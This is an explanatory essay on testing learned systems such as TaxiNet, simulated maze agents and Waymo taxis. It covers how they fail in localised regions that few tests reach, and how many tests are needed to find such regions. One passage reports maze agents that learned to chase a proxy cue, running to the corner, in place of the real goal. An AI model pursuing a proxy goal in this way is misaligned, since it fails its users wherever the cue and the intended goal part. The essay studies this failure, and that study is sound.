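# Mapping where learned systems fail: performance surfaces, failure boundaries and the Swiss-cheese problem in verification

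## What is a performance surface, and what is the Swiss-cheese problem?

Engineers now build many of the decision-making parts of cars, drones and aircraft by training them on data instead of writing out rules. Before anyone relies on such a *learned system*, testers have to judge how it will behave in all the conditions it may meet, but they can try only a small share of them. A *performance surface* is a function that assigns to every possible set of conditions the score the system would earn there, and testers would like to know all of it. Plotted over two conditions, it looks like a landscape, with high ground where the system does well.

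The *Swiss-cheese problem* arises when a system performs well across almost all of its performance surface but fails in small, scattered regions. Most tests fall outside these regions, and the system passes them, even quite close to a region where it fails. Testers can therefore collect a long, accurate record of success for a system that fails every time it meets certain ordinary-looking conditions.

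### Scenarios, scores and failure boundaries

A tester checking whether a car brakes for a pedestrian might describe each test by the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance when she steps out, and the sun's angle above the horizon. These three numbers form a vector, such as x = (50 km/h, 30 m, 8°). A *scenario* is one setting of all the parameters. The *operating space* is the set of all scenarios in which people may use or test the car. The *operating envelope* is the part of that space in which the designers intend the car to perform acceptably.

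The road-vehicle industry has near-equivalents. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, formally defined both terms, arguing that looser wording had caused misunderstandings. The *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the standards body ASAM, describes the operational design domain as the environment of road type, weather and traffic in which a vehicle "can drive safely". A domain defined this way cannot contain a failure, because it includes only the conditions in which the car is safe. Testers need a domain that records what the designers intend, so that they can check the car against it.

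Performance in scenario x is a number f(x). For the braking car, it could be the gap in metres left between bumper and pedestrian, or a grade from 0 to 1. The tester picks a threshold t, the lowest acceptable score, and the car fails at x if f(x) < t. Each connected patch of failing scenarios is a *failure region*, and the *failure boundary* is the set of scenarios that separates passing from failing ones. Where f varies smoothly, f(x) equals t along the boundary. With two parameters, the boundary is a curve, like a contour line on a map.

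A related definition uses jumps in performance instead of a threshold. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, defined a "performance boundary" as a place in the space of scenarios where performance changes abruptly or steeply. In their example, a simulated underwater vehicle had to reach a waypoint on the far side of a 2-km area and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 m on a side, stood in the way. Each scenario consisted of six numbers, two coordinates for each obstacle, and the researchers recorded whether the vehicle reached the waypoint and whether it returned to the recovery point.

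Those two results allow up to four *performance modes*, groups of scenarios in which the system behaves in the same qualitative way. The vehicle turned back whenever it estimated that it lacked the charge to cover the remaining distance, so moving one obstacle slightly could turn a completed mission into an abandoned one. A performance boundary of this kind may separate two modes that are both acceptable. A failure boundary may also lie where performance changes only gradually. Mullins and colleagues also pointed out that a system with only two modes can have any number of boundaries between them if its behaviour alternates as the conditions change.

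So far each scenario has had one definite score, but in practice the same scenario may end differently when it is run twice. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, listed sensor uncertainty, environmental conditions and randomness in the vehicle's own decisions among the causes. For such a system, f(x) is the probability that a run at x ends in failure. The inequality is therefore reversed, and the failure region is where f(x) is *higher* than the tester will tolerate. A single run at x no longer shows whether x is in the failure region, since a scenario with a failure probability of 0.01 passes 99 times in 100. Some of this randomness comes from the choice of parameters, because anything the tester left out of x, such as how wet the road is or the colour of the pedestrian's coat,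 still varies from run to run.

### A square with one hole

A toy example makes these definitions concrete. Let the car's speed range from 10 to 60 km/h and the sun's height from 0° to 50°, and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. The operating space is then a square with sides of length 1, and suppose that the operating envelope covers all of it. Performance is close to a perfect 1 everywhere except around a single dip:

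f(x) = 1 − exp(−r²/2s²)

Here r is the distance from x to the dip's centre, and s, about 0.0425, sets the dip's width. If the centre is at (0.7, 0.3), for example, the dip is centred on 45 km/h with the sun at 15°. The score is 0 there, 0.5 at a distance of 0.05, about 0.94 at 0.1, and above 0.99 beyond 0.13.

With a threshold of 0.5, the failure region is a disc of radius 0.05. In the original units, it extends 2.5 km/h and 2.5° to either side of the centre. Its area is π × 0.05², or about 0.79% of the square, so more than 99% of scenarios pass. The average score over the whole square is 1 − 2πs², or roughly 0.989. Anyone shown only the pass rate and the average score would probably approve the car, even though it fails whenever it drives at 45 km/h with the sun at 15°.

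Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the disc's radius to about 0.091 and its area to 2.6% of the square. Now suppose that the dip, exp(−r²/2s²), is the probability of failure in each scenario, and that the tester tolerates one failure in a thousand runs. The failure region then covers about 7.8% of the square, ten times the area of the original disc, and almost every run near its edge still passes.

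Recording the score instead of only pass or fail can also make a hole easier to find. Scores below 0.99 occur over about 5.2% of the square, which makes the target almost seven times larger than the failure region alone. For a similar reason, Mullins and colleagues also scored their underwater vehicle by its closest approach to each destination and the fuel left at that moment, to see whether graded measures would expose modes that the yes-or-no results lumped together. Recording scores helps only if the score falls gradually towards the hole. If it drops abruptly at the edge, a test just outside gives no sign that the hole is there.

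### Why aircraft tests reach further

Flight testers also face a large operating space, but they have long managed with few tests. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, explains why this works. Aerodynamics predicts where the edges of an aircraft's flight envelope lie. Testers fly near those edges, and if the aircraft behaves as predicted, they infer that it is safe everywhere between them and unsafe beyond. They are also confident that the quantities they vary are the ones that cause the aircraft's behaviour. The same theory applies to different aircraft.

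The method fails completely on the toy square. Nine tests, at the four corners, the midpoints of the sides and the centre, would all return scores indistinguishable from 1. The inference was sound for the aircraft because there was a theory behind the test points, which the square lacks.

Physical systems also have failure pockets. In the early 1970s, the US Army had trouble with spinning, liquid-filled artillery shells that became unstable in flight. In *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Barton (2025) interviewed Bill D'Amico, the engineer who worked on the problem. D'Amico used laboratory experiments and mathematical analysis to explain the instability by the relation between the liquid's resonant frequencies and the frequency at which the shell's axis nodded, then confirmed the explanation with instrumented flights. Testers could therefore use the physics to predict where the failure pocket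 should be. D'Amico later oversaw a small parachute-like glider that steered itself to a delivery point. Although it was autonomous, its guidance relied on a physical model and good aerodynamic data, and he recalled that it needed "only a simple test sequence".

A learned component comes without such an account. Ingram, DeBonis and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, described it as an unknown complex phenomenon that the system has learned from data and nobody has explicitly programmed. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, wrote that testers must explore a "decision envelope" in place of the familiar physical one. They compared autonomous systems with a radar that finds targets by their motion. Theory predicts that the radar will detect fast-moving targets easily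 and struggle with stationary ones, so missing a fast target points to a fault, while missing a stationary one may be unavoidable. For many autonomous systems, they wrote, no theory predicts which problems will be easy and which hard. They excluded simpler devices such as anti-lock brakes, which react to a simple threshold on a well-understood sensor and involve few enough quantities for ordinary testing to work.

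Without a theory, a passed test is, strictly speaking, evidence only about its own scenario. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers* (2026) notes that even an extensive campaign of Monte Carlo simulation, in which testers run a system on many randomly drawn scenarios, leaves the points between the samples unassessed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the consequences of black-box components.

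Porter and colleagues point out that a hole can seem inexplicable because the tester has left out a parameter that matters to the system. In their hypothetical example, a car learns to drive where the edge of the road often coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. The car might use the rise to find the edge, and would pass test after test. On a cliff road with no rise, it would drive off. A tester whose parameters are speed, curvature and daylight would see an unexplained failure among conditions the car handles well. Adding the height of the verge as a parameter explains the failure, because the car stays on the road only where the verge rises. The car processed both roads in the same way, but the tester was wrong about what it was responding to.

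From this they conclude that testers should look for *unpredicted* behaviour more than for bad behaviour, since operators can plan around a failure they can foresee. Some holes may therefore result from the choice of parameters, and a better choice would merge them into one large region that is easier to understand. The cliff example can't show whether most holes are like that, which is an empirical question.

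### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, drawing a map

"Testing for failures" can mean any of three tasks, and success at one can be mistaken for success at another.

*Falsification* is the search for a scenario in which the system violates its requirement. In the toy square, the score at the point (0.72, 0.31) is about 0.13, and that one result refutes the claim that the car is safe throughout its envelope. The search can stop as soon as it finds a violation. If it finds none, the tester has learned little, because there may still be failures in scenarios the search didn't test.

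*Estimating the failure rate* means working out how often the system will fail in use, which depends on both the failure region and how often each scenario occurs. If w(x) is the density with which scenarios occur in operation, the rate is the integral of w(x) over the failing scenarios. When every scenario in the square is equally likely, the rate is 0.79%. For a delivery van that spends a fifth of its winter trips at about 45 km/h under a sun at about 15°, the rate on its winter trips is about 20%, even though the vehicle and its performance surface are the same. Sparrow and colleagues doubted that testers of autonomous systems will usually know w(x), even when no enemy is working to change it.

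A good average can also hide recurring failures. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard studied neural networks trained by trial and error on simple control problems. They found that a typical controller with a high average score still produced many persistent low-scoring runs, and they warned that an adversary could easily exploit them.

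*Mapping* means locating the failure regions. For the toy square, the answer is a disc with a given centre and radius. A complete map also solves the other two problems, since any point inside the disc is a counterexample, and anyone who knows w(x) can compute the rate. But neither a counterexample nor a rate is enough to recover the map. A hundred separate discs of radius 0.005 have the same total area as the single disc of radius 0.05, so an estimated rate of 0.79% fits either arrangement. A driver could avoid the single disc by following one instruction, such as not driving at a particular speed when the sun is low, but no comparable instruction would cover the hundred.

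Mullins and colleagues describe their aim as modelling how the scenario affects the score, so as to find the tests nearest a boundary, rather than detecting faults in the decision software or exhaustively checking a mathematical model of it. Porter and colleagues go further and treat knowledge of where a system does better or worse as the purpose of testing in general. Developers can use this knowledge to locate flaws, leaders to judge whether the system is good where they need it to be, and users, who perhaps have most at stake, to learn when not to rely on it. Mapping takes more effort than falsification because it needs information from the whole space, whereas falsification needs only one failure.

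### Where the phrase comes from

The best-known "Swiss-cheese model" is associated with the psychologist James Reason and concerns accidents in organisations. Each slice of cheese is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a procedure or an inspection, and the holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when holes in successive slices line up. Writers on AI also use the image in this sense. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a set of lesson notes, applies it to stacks of safeguards and cautions that layers with shared blind spots give less protection than one would expect from their number. In the verification problem, there is only one slice, which is the operating envelope of a single system. The holes are the system's failure regions, and entering any one of them is enough for an accident.

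It is unclear who first used the phrase in this second sense. The closest related use describes language models. An undated wiki entry, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives "Swiss-cheese" as another name for what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls jagged intelligence, meaning brilliance in most areas with arbitrary gaps, but it doesn't credit anyone with the "Swiss-cheese" name. The word "holes" has an earlier technical use. In *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, Gebhart and Schrater (2019) applied it to gaps in a network's pattern of internal activity that leave it blind to regions of its inputs. They described those holes as effectively dense in the input space, unlike a few isolated failures in an otherwise reliable region.

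US defence researchers were discussing this worry under other names by January 2021. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), the slides of a panel at a University of Maryland research laboratory, includes a presentation by Sandeep Neema, then a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA. On one slide he wrote, "Undefined behaviors lurk around regions of well-defined behavior", and called classical notions of coverage meaningless for learned systems. On the same panel, Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, listed "huge non-convex state spaces" among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems.

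Zacharias's slide doesn't define "non-convex", but the mathematical meaning fits the problem well. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. If the acceptable scenarios in the toy square formed a convex set, passing tests at the four corners would prove the whole square safe. This is the flight tester's inference in its simplest form. The hole at (0.7, 0.3) makes the set non-convex, because the scenarios (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3) both score about 0.94 but their midpoint scores 0.

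## Do learned systems really fail in scattered regions, and why?

The toy square has a hole because its formula includes one. To find out whether real learned systems have such holes, researchers have to measure performance in many scenarios and plot the results. They have done this for an aircraft on a runway and for simulated agents in a maze, and the regions where the systems failed had quite different shapes in the two cases.

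### An aircraft that lost the centreline

TaxiNet was an experimental system that Boeing built to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimated the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the line and its heading angle. A hand-written controller turned those two numbers into a steering command.

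*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios from a description of the operating space, runs them and scores the outcomes. The result is old and the network was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, so we can infer little from it about how often a current system would fail. The study is still useful because the researchers worked out why the failures happened.

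Each scenario had six parameters. Three gave the aircraft's starting position and heading, and the others were the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 m to either side of the line and at an angle of up to 30°. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The researchers chose the ranges so that this was always possible. Boeing did not tell them which images it had used for training, so they had no hint of where the gaps might be.

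In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. The failures were very unevenly spread. Plots of the score against each parameter showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It behaved much the same along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where it veered off completely. Another runway crosses there, and the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings.

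At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Bright light could not explain the afternoon result, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that cloud made the shadow much fainter. They reran the clear-sky scenarios with the aircraft always starting in the same place, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without the shadows.

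They also reran the failing scenarios with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed, so the fault lay in the network, not the hand-written controller. They had suspected that a tyre mark on the runway might contribute to the failures and included it as a parameter, but dropped it when it made almost no difference.

The researchers then trained new versions of the network, using as many images as Boeing had.

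| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the broader samples removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the failures at the crossing. Training on extra images from the crossing usually kept the aircraft on the runway there, though it still tended to stray several metres from the line. The network trained on those extra images also did worse along the rest of the runway than the two networks trained on the broader samples.

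In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network in the second row, using 20% more images. Its overall success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the new images showed all kinds of conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing, where the network had been failing.

TaxiNet is good evidence that failures cluster in particular conditions, but weaker evidence that they are scattered. A plot against one parameter combines results from every setting of the other five, so it can reveal a broad band of failures but easily miss a small pocket.

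### A maze mapped square by square

Researchers can test a simpler system across a whole slice of its operating space. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find a piece of cheese in a 13-by-13-square maze. In most of the training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always ran to the corner did almost as well as one that looked for the cheese. The researchers varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

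They compared ordinary training, on randomly drawn mazes, with methods designed to be more robust. These methods look for mazes in which the agent has high *regret*, meaning it earns much less reward than the best possible agent would, and train on those mazes more often. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the wrong place until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all avoided this error when the share was 1%, and some avoided it at even lower shares.

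To see where each agent failed, the researchers fixed the walls and the mouse's starting square, then placed the cheese on each of the 122 remaining open squares in turn. They coloured each square by the agent's average reward when the cheese was there. The resulting heatmap is a two-parameter performance surface with no untested points.

In the heatmaps, agents generally succeeded for a larger share of cheese positions as the training method improved, or as they met more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Some agents trained with the robust methods still had what the researchers called "blind spots", particular cheese positions where they did badly. These blind spots are the closest match to the Swiss-cheese picture in either study.

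Each heatmap shows only one of eight agents trained in the same way, in a single layout of walls. The walls could also seal off some squares, where every agent would fail, so a low-reward square is a blind spot only if the mouse could have reached it. The walls and the starting square are parameters too, and each heatmap holds them fixed, so two blind spots that look separate on it may be connected through other layouts or starting squares.

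### Waymo's average and its bad region

Unlike those two systems, Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers, and by several measures their average record is very good. According to company figures reported by Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, they had 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

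On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Starting 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department's spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones with workers present.

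Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, in which several cars entered closed sections, and was restarting them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). A recall report that the company filed in June listed more than a dozen such incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). After the November order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them but kept operating as normal on ordinary streets.

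The good average is compatible with the bad region. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it added nothing to the crash count. Even if twenty incursions had each injured someone, injury crashes would have risen only from about 185 to 205, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%, a change that someone watching the average would hardly have noticed.

Breaking the average down by city shows some of the variation. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Some of the gap may come from differences between the human drivers in those cities. A breakdown by city also would not isolate performance at construction closures.

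I would not read too much into the incidents about the *shape* of the region, though.

 

A count of incursions does not give a failure rate without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. The cars might fail at most freeway closures, or only at those with an unusual arrangement of cones. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but they recurred after the company made changes meant to stop them. The incidents alone also do not show whether the fault lay in a learned component, a map or a hand-written rule.

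### How the holes arise

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs on the training examples are close to correct, but it doesn't check the outputs on any other inputs. Many settings of those numbers may fit the training examples equally well yet give different outputs on inputs between those examples, so performance there depends on which setting training happens to reach.

Filling gaps in the training data can reduce failures. Two versions of TaxiNet learned from training sets of the same size that covered the same conditions, but one set was a random sample, which leaves clumps and gaps, and the other was evenly spread. The network trained on the evenly spread set left the runway in 0.6% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the other network. The comparison involves only one network of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference.

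At the crossing, however, the markings were hidden, so each image held less information about where the centreline was. A lack of examples does not explain the failures there. Starting points in the random sample were spread evenly along 2,000 m of runway, so about 7.5% of its images came from the 150 m around the crossing, and the retrained network still failed there.

Gaps in training data are hardest to avoid where several conditions combine. Suppose that snow, dusk and a parked lorry each appear in 10,000 of 100,000 training images, independently of one another. All three would appear together in only about 100 images, and a fourth condition, equally common and independent, would cut this to about 10. With 20 yes-or-no conditions there are 1,048,576 combinations, so 100,000 images must miss at least nine in ten of them.

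Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, proposed measuring which combinations of conditions a test set lacks and adding examples of them. They noted that the missing combinations can include unlikely ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so testers still have to judge which are likely enough to matter.

A missing combination does little harm if the effects of its conditions add up. If dusk lowers the score by 0.1 and snow lowers it by 0.1, a tester can guess that both together lower it by 0.2. But TaxiNet's response to cloud depended on the hour. Stratus cloud lowered the score at 8 am and raised it at 2 pm, so a tester could not have predicted the score on clear afternoons from the average effects of cloud and hour.

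Systems also fail when they rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer and the cue stops accompanying it. The maze agents show how training allows this. Let α be the share of training mazes in which running to the corner and finding the cheese require different behaviour, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible (0.01 below if α is 1%). If training stops once average reward is within ε of the best, it cannot rule out this agent when α ≤ ε.

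Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this result. Their proof shows only that such an agent can survive training, but their experiments with ordinary training produced agents of this kind. Such an agent fails wherever following the cue doesn't lead to the goal, which in the maze can be most of the squares.

Finally, a neural network's output need not change smoothly, or in only one direction, as a condition gets worse. Many networks consist of units that output zero up to some input level and then rise in a straight line. Two such units can compute the tent-shaped function T(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|, which climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into a second copy gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give 512. If a score above 0.5 counts as a pass, a network of twenty units can therefore pass in 512 separate intervals along a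 single parameter and fail between them. The architecture allows this, though training seldom produces anything so extreme.

In measurements on real networks, the distance to the nearest failure varies widely between inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each image, they estimated the largest pixel change that the network could provably tolerate without changing its answer. In 11 of the networks, these tolerances fitted a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, for example, the tolerances for the middle 95% of images would span a fifty-fold range, and the safe margin around one passed test would be a poor guide to the margin around another.

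Images that were fragile for one network tended, with some exceptions, to be fragile for the others, which suggests that part of the cause lies in the images or the task. The study considered worst-case changes to pixels, not changes in weather or time of day. It is evidence that robustness margins vary between images, but it doesn't locate failure regions in an operating space like TaxiNet's.

### Ordinary programs have holes too

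Systems that don't use learning can have holes too. The underwater vehicle had an abrupt performance boundary because a simple rule made it turn back when it estimated that its battery was too low. Decades ago, software researchers were already studying the shape of failure regions in hand-written programs.

Paul Ammann and John Knight, in *Data Diversity* (1988), examined the inputs that made such programs fail and plotted cross-sections of the failure regions. They proposed that when a program fails, it should be run again on a slightly altered input that should lead to an equivalent answer. If the failure region is small, the new input may fall outside it.

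Later work on adaptive random testing, a method that spreads each new test away from earlier ones, sorted failure patterns into blocks, strips and points. All three are easy to produce in a square with sides of length 1:

- A programmer forgets to handle the case where x is between 0.6 and 0.7 and y is between 0.2 and 0.3. The program fails in a *block* that covers 1% of the square.
- A program should change its behaviour when x + y reaches 1, but the programmer typed 1.02. It fails in a diagonal *strip* that covers about 2%.
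- A program divides by a quantity that is zero only at a few separate inputs, and fails at those isolated *points*.

T. Y. Chen, H. Leung and I. K. Mak, who introduced the method in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2004), expected blocks and strips to be more common than points. TaxiNet's failures at the crossing resemble a strip because they occupy a narrow range of one parameter and much of the range of the others.

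A tester can learn more from one failure in a conventional program than from one in a network. Someone who finds a failing input in the strip can trace it to the number 1.02, work out the whole failure region from that line of code and correct it, usually without affecting anything else. A network has no such line, so Fremont and colleagues needed a new experiment to explain the shadow failures. Their fixes for the failures at the crossing also had side effects. The network trained from scratch with extra images of the crossing had the best overall success rate but did worse along the rest of the runway, and further training on such images lowered another network's overall success rate.

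### How far the cheese picture fits

Many of the failures in these studies covered wide, continuous ranges of conditions. TaxiNet failed throughout the early morning, at one end of the range of times. Starting at an extreme angle or far from the centreline, both towards the edge of the tested space, also caused failures. A flight tester who went straight to the limits would have found these problems quickly, but could easily have missed the crossing and the clear afternoons, which lie well inside the limits. So there are holes in the interior, but they can be wide.

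The picture of scattered failures probably fits better as a system improves. In the maze, poorly trained agents failed over large areas, while better-trained agents had blind spots at particular positions. Retraining likewise removed TaxiNet's broad dependence on the time of day before it had fixed the failures at the crossing. Developers would plausibly find and fix the largest failure regions first, but two small simulated systems are weak evidence for a general rule.

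The studies also had little chance of detecting very small holes outside the maze. On average, only 0.4 of the 4,000 random runs would have landed in a hole covering one ten-thousandth of TaxiNet's operating space, so the lack of such holes in the plots is no evidence that they don't exist.

Whether failures look scattered also depends partly on which parameters they are plotted against. TaxiNet's score on clear afternoons rose and fell irregularly with the time of day, so a tester would have seen several separate bad periods. The same failures might form one or two compact regions if plotted against the position of the shadow in the image. The cliff-road example illustrated this with an imaginary car, and the shadow experiment suggests that it can happen in a real network. The evidence so far supports the claim that learned systems fail in localised regions inside their operating envelopes,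 but it gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that those regions are typically numerous, tiny and unconnected.

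## How many tests does it take to hit a small failure region?

A tester who does not know where a system fails can draw scenarios independently and uniformly at random. If the failure region fills a fraction v of the operating space, each test misses it with probability 1 − v, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − v)^n.

For the hole in the toy square, v is about 0.00785, and a hundred random tests all miss it 45% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1 − v)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v), which is 380 tests here. When v is small, this minimum is close to 3/v, so a region a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many tests.

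Finding every region is much harder than finding one. If a hundred discs of radius 0.005 have the same total area, 380 tests still have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, but on average they hit only about three. Hitting all hundred with 95% probability takes about 96,000 tests.

### How extra factors shrink the target

The toy car has two parameters, which test designers usually call *factors*. Suppose its failures depended on ten factors, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the failure region were a ball of the same radius, 0.05. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume π⁵r¹⁰/120, which here is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. A 95% chance of hitting it would take about 12 trillion random tests, or roughly 380 years at a thousand simulations a second.

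A region can also be wide in every factor and still fill little of the space. A ten-dimensional cube that fills 0.79% of the space, the same share as the original disc, spans 62% of each factor's range.

The 12 trillion tests are needed only if all ten factors affect the failure. If the car fails at a certain speed and sun height whatever the values of the other eight factors, the failure region extends across their full ranges. It then fills 0.79% of the ten-dimensional space, and 380 tests are enough again.

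### What a clean record shows

A tester whose n tests all pass can use the same equation to bound the failure rate. The upper bound is the rate p at which all n tests would pass 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 380 passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.79%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This calculation applies the rule of three, counting each mile as a test.

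The rule gives no information about where the failures are. The bound is the same whether they form a single hole, are scattered over a thousand places, or don't exist.

It also requires independent tests, which logs from a moving vehicle rarely provide. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a safety monitor that allows or blocks each manoeuvre a car proposes. They treated its decisions as independent draws from a stable pattern of use, but cautioned that this is approximate at best because successive decisions may be linked. In their made-up log, six consecutive decisions come from a car approaching an object, as the distance falls from 24.6 m to 20.9 m. Counting these as six independent tests would overstate the evidence.

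The number of tests also depends on the distribution the tester draws them from. In the earlier example, a fifth of the delivery van's winter trips fall in the hole. A tester who samples from those trips needs 14 tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure, compared with 380 when every scenario is equally likely. If one summer trip in 10,000 falls in the hole, a tester who samples summer trips needs about 30,000 tests. Importance sampling therefore draws more tests where failures seem likely and then reweights the results.

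A test record with no failures under one pattern of use can therefore mislead under another. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated the size of this effect in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, with nuclear protection software in mind. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If real demands arrive in the same proportions, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.001. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.040.

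The bound rises because the class has only six tests. Passing all six is compatible with a failure probability as high as 39% in that class. If the class makes up 10.2% of demands, it could add about 4 percentage points to the overall failure probability. Adding 300 tests to that class lowers the worst-case bound to about 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the original bound, as long as no class's share of demands rises by more than ten percentage points.

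### Grids and Latin hypercubes

Testers can also place their tests on a full *grid* instead of at random, which takes k^d tests for k levels of each of d factors. If they divide the space into equal cells and test the centre of each, no scenario is further from a test than half a cell's diagonal, √d/(2k). In the toy square, 15 levels each of speed and sun height bring that distance below 0.05, so a grid of 225 tests is certain to hit a disc of radius 0.05 centred anywhere in the square, whereas 380 random tests have only a 95% chance.

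This advantage disappears as factors are added. With ten factors, the same guarantee requires 32 levels of each, or 32¹⁰ tests, about 94 times as many as random testing needs for its 95% chance. Most of the extra tests are needed to cover the far corners of the cells.

A grid also repeats the same few values of each factor. Those 225 tests include only 15 different speeds, so the car could pass every test and still fail in a narrow band between two of those speeds. *Space-filling designs* are meant to avoid this by spreading tests more evenly. In a Latin hypercube, a common space-filling design, the tester divides each factor's range into n equal slices and places n tests so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one.

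A Latin hypercube of n tests guarantees a test in any band at least 2/n wide along a single factor, because such a band must contain a whole slice. The crossing where TaxiNet failed took up 7.5% of the tested length of runway, so a Latin hypercube of 27 tests is certain to include a test that starts there, however many other factors vary. Random sampling needs 39 tests for a 95% chance of including one.

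The design is much less useful for finding failures that depend on two factors together. If each factor has 20 slices, a pair of factors has 400 cells, and one Latin hypercube of 20 tests reaches only 20 of them. Donovan, Burrage and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimates of the coverage of parameter space* that k separate Latin hypercubes with n slices reach an expected share of about 1 − e^(−k/n) of the cells. Twenty hypercubes, or 400 tests, reach about 64% of the cells, while 400 random tests reach 63% and a 20-by-20 grid reaches all 400. Orthogonal sampling, which also balances the tests across larger blocks of the space, has the same expected coverage as Latin hypercubes.

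### Covering every combination of a few factors

Some testers start from a normal scenario and change one factor at a time. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a team that tries this on a sensor's detection distance but abandons it because it cannot reveal interactions between factors. The team then tests every combination of factors, with each factor set either low or high, which takes 2^k tests for k factors.

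*Combinatorial testing* is a compromise. The tester chooses a number t and builds a set of tests, a *covering array*, in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. With three yes-or-no factors and t = 2, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Rain | Night | Pedestrian in dark coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
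| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

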